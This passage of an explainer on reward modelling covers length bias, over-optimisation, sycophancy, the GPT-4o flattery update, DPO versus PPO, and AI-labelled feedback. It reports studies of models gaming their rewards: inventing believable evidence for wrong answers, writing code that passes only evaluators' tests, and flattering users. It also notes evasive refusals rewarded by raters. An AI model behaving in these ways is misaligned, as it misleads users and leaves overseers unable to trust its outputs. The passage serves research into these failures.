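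The model judged more than length. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the model chose the original 97.2% of the time. People favoured the shorter edits less often than edits in general, so some of the preference for length may have come from the raters. The remaining gap of about 14 points came from the reward model.

Policies learn to exploit this preference for length, as Stiennon's did when it wrote longer summaries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a later example from Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a model trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes wrote longer but worse answers. Developers can subtract a length penalty from the score, as NVIDIA and StepFun do, but this also penalises long answers to questions that need them. Adding comparisons in which the shorter output is better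 addresses the cause more directly, because length then stops predicting the raters' choices.

A reward model can also fail to register a quality at all. Huo and colleagues trained small classifiers to read qualities such as harmlessness from the hidden states of existing reward models. For one 13-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier identified harmless answers with 54.5% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary chat model of the same size. The classifier for a different reward model, with 2 billion parameters, also scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that both classifiers were just choosing the more common label.

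### Convincing mistakes

Anthropic's 2022 preference model sometimes scored a polished but wrong answer above an admission of ignorance. A policy trained on such scores might learn to write wrong answers that also convince people. Wen and colleagues tested this by separately measuring whether answers were correct, whether people judged them correct, and how much reward they earned in training.

In their main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model using PPO with one of two reward models, one trained on general votes from LMArena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. In a separate programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest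 tests for each problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output as correct and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
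|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests people thought to run. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

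The evaluators remained careful. They used all three minutes allowed for each reading question and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused most of the effect.

However, the evaluators had only three minutes, and reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Better-resourced raters might have resisted it. But people with no time limit made the judgements behind the task-specific reward model, and training against it still produced misleading answers.

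New comparisons would have exposed the over-optimised summaries in Stiennon's project, because labellers disliked them. But Wen's evaluators approved of the misleading outputs, so their comparisons would have reinforced the problem.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when the facts or the situation call for something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

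P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature counts, and σ is again the logistic function. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what the larger network had learned.

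Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so they should prefer a sycophantic response mainly when it contains no obvious error.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared the model's scores for a persuasive response that agreed with the user and a response that corrected the user. The model scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions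 it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because the corrections gave no details, while the researchers had used a related preference model to select each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. Corrections with explanations are a fairer test. Crowdworkers, too, usually preferred those corrections, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access, so this experiment measured whether people could recognise a persuasive falsehood rather than whether they enjoyed agreement.

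Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two forms of it, including the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes, but that tendency rose during reinforcement learning, as did the tendency to praise work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The researchers also found a simple partial remedy. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same preference model then selected responses that were less sycophantic, so it could detect truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested. A perfect judge of truth would have done much better.

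Agreement is often the right response, and Sharma's feature analysis didn't separate justified agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The model's labels for response pairs and single answers are fallible, but on a sample of 299 they matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

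The next table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a newer dataset with raters from five countries.

| Users' claims | Anthropic's comparisons | LMArena votes | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
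| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. This weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. LMArena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement most strongly when a moral claim was invalid. Who the raters are and what they are told to do seem to matter, but the prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, so the table doesn't show what caused the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these comparisons, and a reward model might learn a broader preference for agreement even if most of the agreement in its training data is justified.

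Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In another experiment, the team asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. The team used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of instructions, and on a version favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps.

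The researchers chose those values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that optimisation can amplify a bias in the instructions, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

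On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

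For example, suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 on the main signal and 1.0 in users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neither signal changes between the two rows, but reinforcement learning would push the policy in opposite directions, so a signal that is useful at a low weight can do harm at a higher one.

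OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can be risky, but it doesn't establish that they were the main cause of the sycophancy.

The tests before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

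### Values from the pretrained model

A reward model's scores can reflect what the network learned before it was trained on human comparisons, as well as the raters' preferences, especially for outputs unlike those the raters judged.

Researchers can look for such preferences by asking a question with a one-word answer and scoring every token in the model's vocabulary as the reply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes this test on ten public reward models, with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. Skywork's models included some based on Google's Gemma with 27 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 8 billion. Because these models differ in size as well as base model, this comparison alone can't identify the cause.

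*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces one difference between reward models back to the pretrained models they came from. Reward models based on Llama tended to favour words related to agency, a psychologist's term for qualities like achievement and independence. Those based on Gemma tended to favour words related to communion, which covers qualities like love and belonging. The researchers found the same difference in the chat models that developers had turned into reward models, and in the pretrained models those chat models were built on.

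Language models don't produce scores, so the researchers compared the probabilities that they gave to words. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this possible. If we treat one model as the reference and the other as the trained policy, we can rearrange the formula to find the reward that would turn the first into the second:

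*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) + a constant

Suppose Llama gives the word "freedom" a probability of 4% and Gemma gives it 1%, while Llama gives "love" 2% and Gemma gives it 8%. With β = 1 and Gemma as the reference, and ignoring the constant, "freedom" gets an implicit reward of 1.39 and "love" gets −1.39. This example uses invented numbers to show how a difference between two language models can look like a difference in values.

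The match between reward models and the pretrained models they were built from is good evidence that reward models inherit preferences. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because raters seldom compare one-word answers and developers seldom train policies to write them. A preference that appears in single words might have little effect on the score of a full answer about a tax form. It could matter more for questions about how to live, where two answers may be equally accurate but emphasise different values.

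### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer output A and 40% strongly prefer output B. If everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B's. The fit would be the same if every person were undecided and chose A 60% of the time.

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy then writes A about 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who strongly prefer B almost never get it.

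Strength of preference can influence the score if people with mild preferences choose less consistently. In the next table, we assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. We also assume that benefits can be compared between people, though philosophers and economists dispute this. The benefits are in the same units as the scores.

| Benefit of A to the 60% | Benefit of B to the 40% | Average benefit of choosing A over B | Share of choices for A | Fitted score of A minus B |
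|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.4 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.8 | 53% | +0.12 |
| 2 | 50 | −18.8 | 53% | +0.11 |

B has the higher average benefit in every row, but its fitted score is higher only in the first. In the last row, the minority's preference is ten times as strong as in the row above, yet the gap between the fitted scores hardly changes. People who prefer B by 5 points already choose it more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference has almost no effect on their choices.

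When there are more than two outputs and raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the outputs by their total wins. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each score balance, so each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

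The Borda count can reverse a majority's choice. Suppose 60 people rank three outputs A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Wins against the other two | Total wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 against B, 60 against C | 120 |
| B | 40 against A, 100 against C | 140 |
| C | 40 against A, 0 against B | 40 |

The fitted model puts B first and predicts that about 58% of people prefer it to A, although 60% prefer A to B. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without C, which nobody ranks first, the same people's preferences would have put A ahead. The score can therefore depend on which other outputs the developer sampled. A neural network shares its weights across many prompts, so a real reward model will follow this rule only approximately.

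Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences, suggests that no formula will remove every problem of this kind. Lambert points to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which proves that when voters give only rankings of three or more options, no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness conditions at once. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Developers could avoid this limit if they could measure the strength of everyone's preferences on a common scale, but choices between outputs don't provide one.

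Lambert also doubts that raters have fixed preferences for a score to capture. The classic argument for representing preferences by a single number, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, assumes that those preferences are complete, consistent and stable enough to obey a few axioms. Lambert argues that preferences in RLHF break nearly all of these assumptions, since they change with time, context and the wording of the question. In a 2024 position paper led by Conitzer, he and his co-authors argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback counts and how to combine it.

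### Separate scores or one shared score

Developers can respond to disagreement by fitting a separate score for each group of people. In the first row of the earlier table, choosing A gives the 60% a benefit of 1 and deprives the 40% of a benefit of 5. A developer with both scores can choose B because it has the higher average, or A because more people prefer it. If the generative model receives a user's group as input, it can give each user the option their group prefers. Separate scores don't settle the ethical question, but the developer must then answer it openly instead of leaving it to the training formula.

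A reward model could instead predict a range of scores. In the same example, the difference between A and B would have an average of −1.4 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. If everyone preferred B by 1.4, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. A policy could then treat the first case as disputed and the second as settled. However, anonymous votes on one pair can't show whether the population is divided or everyone is unsure. To find out, developers would need repeated judgements from the same people, or at least some information about who made each choice.

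There are also good reasons to keep one shared score. Dividing the comparisons between groups leaves less data for each. At the rate Stiennon's team measured, training five separate reward models on equal fifths of the data would lower each model's accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. The loss might be worthwhile if the groups differed greatly, but not if they mostly agreed. People also belong to many groups at once, and a developer may not know which ones matter for a particular request.

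Tailoring answers to people can also make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. Profiles of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic and the experiment didn't involve group-specific rewards, but a reward model fitted to one group's choices could similarly push a language model to confirm what that group already believes.

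After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It proposed to keep a shared default, let users adjust it or choose among several personalities, and look for more democratic ways to set the default. This approach works for differences in taste, such as how formal or long an answer should be, but less well for factual questions, where an answer should not be rewarded just because the user wants to hear it.

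## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model first. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO combines the Bradley–Terry formula and KL penalty used in RLHF into a single loss.

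### Deriving the loss

RLHF starts with a score and searches for the best policy under it. Rafailov and colleagues instead started with a policy and calculated which score would make it the best one.

1. *Write down the best policy.* With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a score *r* is π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

2. *Solve for the score.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. To calculate *Z*, a developer would have to add up a term for every output the model could possibly write, which isn't feasible.

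3. *Insert the score into the Bradley–Terry formula.* The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log *Z*, and the subtraction removes it:

   P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

4. *Train the policy to predict the raters' choices.* The loss has the same form as a reward model's:

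   loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward model's score and is called the implied reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to generate the output.

In the earlier example with two outputs, the reference model wrote each half the time, and a score difference of 1 with β = 0.5 led to a policy that wrote the better one 88% of the time and the worse one 12%. The implied reward recovers the score difference from those probabilities. The better output's implied reward is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5), or 0.28, and the worse output's is 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5), or −0.71. These differ by 1, apart from rounding.

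If 73 of 100 raters choose the first output, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, DPO with β = 0.5 converges to a policy that writes that output 88% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs would reach only 73%.

As in reward-model training, the loss pushes the chosen output up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder when the implied reward ranks them in the wrong order, but here it acts on the outputs' log-probabilities. Because the same weights affect both outputs, an update can still make the chosen one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method that didn't adjust the strength of the push in this way could make the model's text degenerate.

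### What disappears and what remains

DPO needs no reward model or value function, so only two networks have to be in memory, the policy and the reference model, instead of four. During training, the policy calculates the probabilities of outputs already in the dataset and doesn't generate text, which makes DPO about as simple to run as supervised fine-tuning.

DPO still requires comparisons and inherits their faults, such as a bias towards long or flattering answers. The trained policy is also a kind of reward model, since anyone with both the policy and the reference model can calculate the implied reward of a new output.

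### When the two methods should agree

With a perfectly fitted reward model and perfect reinforcement learning, RLHF should reach the same policy as DPO if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons cover the possible outputs well enough, and the policy can represent the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that an implied reward can match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But the proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of every output independently.

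*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the comparisons cover too few responses, DPO can raise the probability of responses missing from them. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison says that A beats B. The DPO loss is as low as possible whenever the policy never writes B, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits perfectly. RLHF can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 11% to 23%.

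PPO applies the KL penalty to text the policy currently generates, whereas DPO measures the policy's change only on the recorded pairs. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) describes a related difference in theory, where DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy training could reach, often a much stronger condition than RLHF's.

Good coverage is hard to achieve with long outputs because so many are possible. Ye and colleagues considered using responses from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to train a 2-billion-parameter one. The average KL divergence between the two was 456 nats, so the larger model's responses would be a poor guide to what the smaller one tends to write. Poor coverage also harms reward models.

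*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with full coverage and unlimited data. Its example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^−θ and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely.

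Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes B, the best response, less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model lowers θ, because it takes the rewards of all three responses into account. With β = 2, the results are:

| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
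| After DPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| After RLHF | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

If most comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would move in the right direction. The outcome depends on which pairs the developer collected, because a policy that can't match every preference will match the most frequent ones best.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, so the example doesn't show how large this problem is in practice. Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds an adjustable term to each output's implied reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. DPO raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, while AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. This suggests that plain DPO left room for improvement, but they didn't test RLHF on language models.

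In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO can outperform RLHF when the reward model is too limited, and that RLHF can outperform DPO when the policy is too limited. If both have the same limitations, a version of DPO that collects comparisons during training can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

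### Controlled comparisons

Early experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Stiennon's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and used GPT-4 to judge the results against summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither policy had been trained on.

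But PPO is sensitive to its settings, so comparing DPO with a poorly tuned PPO can make DPO look better than it is. Xu and colleagues started with a model that solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, PPO raised it to 44.4%. They also compared their tuned PPO with DPO on Anthropic's chat comparisons, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties.

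In the same study, PPO beat DPO by far more on competitive programming. PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model wrote no working programs. Because the reward came from running test cases, this is evidence that reinforcement learning works better than DPO, but not that a learned reward model does.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and gave both methods the same labelled comparisons from each of five datasets. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. It scored higher on code (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but lower on truthfulness (by 2.5).

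The choice of comparison data affected scores much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. With the best dataset, UltraFeedback, PPO reached 62.2, and increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the score only to 62.8.

More recent results suggest that DPO performs worse because it trains on old outputs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, in which a separate preference model labels new outputs from the policy. Iterative DPO consistently did better. The separate preference model also judged generated outputs more accurately than DPO's implied reward did.

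Changing the DPO loss may help less than changing the data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Li (2026) in which none of 20 variants of the loss outperformed plain DPO after a correction for the number of tests.

### Over-optimisation and falling probabilities

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, across models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had found much the same with separate reward models. The implied reward is fitted to the same limited comparisons as an ordinary reward model, so it can be just as wrong about outputs that nobody judged.

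A stranger failure is that the *preferred* outputs often become less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains, the loss depends on the chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's, and places no direct limit on either. Suppose the reference model gives each output in a pair a probability of 10%, leaving 80% for all other outputs. With β = 0.5, these two policies have the same loss:

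| Policy | Chosen output | Rejected output | All other outputs | Difference in implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output rises | 20% | 2.7% | 77.3% | 1 |
| Both outputs fall | 5% | 0.68% | 94.3% | 1 |

This couldn't happen in the two-output example, where any probability that one output lost had to go to the other. Here it can go to outputs that appear in no comparison. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the displacement benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

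Once the probability of a preferred response starts to fall during training, it tends to keep falling. In an experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a preferred response becomes less likely, cut that figure to 4.21%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that the probabilities of preferred responses also fall on held-out test data.

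According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several research groups attribute drops in the preferred response's likelihood to pairs in which the two responses are very similar. A correct solution and one with a single wrong step share most of their text, so an update that makes the wrong one less likely can easily make the correct one less likely too. This might help explain why several studies found that DPO harmed performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few other responses are correct.

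One remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen output likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, training with such a term largely prevented the fall, but the study included no run without it for comparison. Reinforcement learning has a different safeguard, because if probability moves to bad outputs, the policy starts to produce them and the reward model can give them low scores, if it is accurate on those outputs.

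### Choosing between them

A separate reward model is most useful when a developer wants to judge outputs that aren't in the original comparisons. It can filter training data, select the best of several outputs or label new pairs for another round of DPO. Xu and colleagues used one to label new pairs while training a model to answer safely. Ordinary DPO produced safe answers 71.8% of the time, and four rounds with fresh outputs raised this to 99.9%. PPO's answers were about as safe and, according to the evaluation model, considerably more helpful.

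The reward model can also be larger than the policy, whereas DPO's implied reward comes from the policy itself. In Ivison's best-of-16 test, a 13-billion-parameter reward model improved the Tülu 2 model's average by 5.8 points, and a 70-billion-parameter one improved it by 10.3. Reinforcement learning can also use prompts for which nobody has compared outputs. The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to run PPO on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

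However, DPO has fewer parts to build and tune than PPO. Ivison and colleagues describe it as cheaper, faster and easier to engineer, mainly because PPO has to generate outputs during training, which is slow. For a small team with a good set of comparisons, PPO's average gain of 0.7 points may not justify the extra work. The saving from DPO can be larger for agents that take many steps to finish a task. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers chose DPO to avoid the cost of running the agent throughout training. They sampled several attempts at each task in advance, paired the two highest-scoring with the two lowest-scoring, and trained on about 21,000 of these pairs.

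Developers have published successful recipes with and without a separate reward model. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as strong models trained with DPO, but they recommend combining UltraFeedback, a large reward model and PPO. The recent recipes from NVIDIA, Z.ai and StepFun also use a learned judge and reinforcement learning.

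## Written judgements, step-by-step scores and automatic checks

DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from recorded comparisons. Other developers keep a separate score but change what produces it. They use language models as raters, train reward models to write a judgement before giving a verdict, or score each step of a solution instead of the whole. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

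### Language models as raters

The crowdworkers who labelled harmlessness for Anthropic's first 2022 assistant tended to reward it for refusing to engage. In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with ones from a language model, which applied 16 principles that the researchers wrote and called a constitution. They still used human comparisons to train the new assistant to be helpful.

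1. *Revise.* A model trained only for helpfulness answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The same model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrites it. The team repeats this four times per prompt and fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

2. *Compare.* The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. Another language model reads them along with one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and answers A or B. The probabilities it gives to the two letters become the label.

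3. *Fit the preference model.* The team mixes 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trains a preference model on both. Reinforcement learning then works as before.

Because each label is a probability, the loss needs a term for each reply:

loss = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

Here *p* is the probability the language model gave to A, and *d* is the preference model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is lowest when σ(*d*) equals *p*, so the best *d* is 0.85 for a label of 70% and 0.41 for a label of 60%. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. When the language model reasoned in words first, it usually committed to one reply, and its probabilities were too close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained assistant's replies less extreme.

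Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. However, Anthropic had not discouraged evasive replies when it collected those labels, whereas it told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer replies that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that dodged the question. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer standard rather than a better rater.

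A written standard is easier to change than a set of human labels. When some replies seemed too accusatory, the researchers reworded the principles, which seemed to help. But AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation. After too much training, the assistant answered most of the provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels compared with human ones

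Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then used each to train a much smaller policy. People judged the policies' outputs.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
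| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. Both policies wrote longer outputs than the supervised model, but still outperformed it after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

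The labelling model was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have improved only by learning from a more capable model. To check, Lee and colleagues had a model the same size as the policy label the summaries. People still preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the supervised model 68% of the time.

In another experiment, a small language model replaced the reward model and rated each output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each number. If it gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, for example, the rating was 7.5. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from a language model of the same size. One possible reason is that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs becomes less reliable as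 the policy changes. But direct rating requires running a general language model on every output.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. At those prices, the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier budget would cost $3,000 with AI labels instead of $33,500 with human ones. The gap has probably widened since. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labels for hateful TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each from humans and about 0.1 cents each from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Preference labels would cost more from either source, because comparing two long answers takes more reading than classifying a short comment.

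Collecting more labels, whether from humans or AI, reduces random error but not consistent bias. Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias", while AI labels tend to be less noisy but more biased. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

The order of the answers can also bias a labelling model. Lee and colleagues found that this was especially common in smaller models. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label becomes 55%. Averaging corrects for position but not for a preference for longer or more flattering answers, because that preference affects the result in both orders.

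People and language models can label more accurately together than people can alone. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tested labelling methods against their human-verified labels, people without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on clear-cut pairs and 76% on subjective ones. Language models given human guidance and similar labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. This test may favour the combined method, because the people who verified the reference labels could also consult AI assistants.

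### Reward models that reason in words

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation. Developers can instead ask a language model to explain which answer is better and then read the verdict from its text. This method is known as LLM-as-a-judge. A generative reward model is a language model trained for this task.

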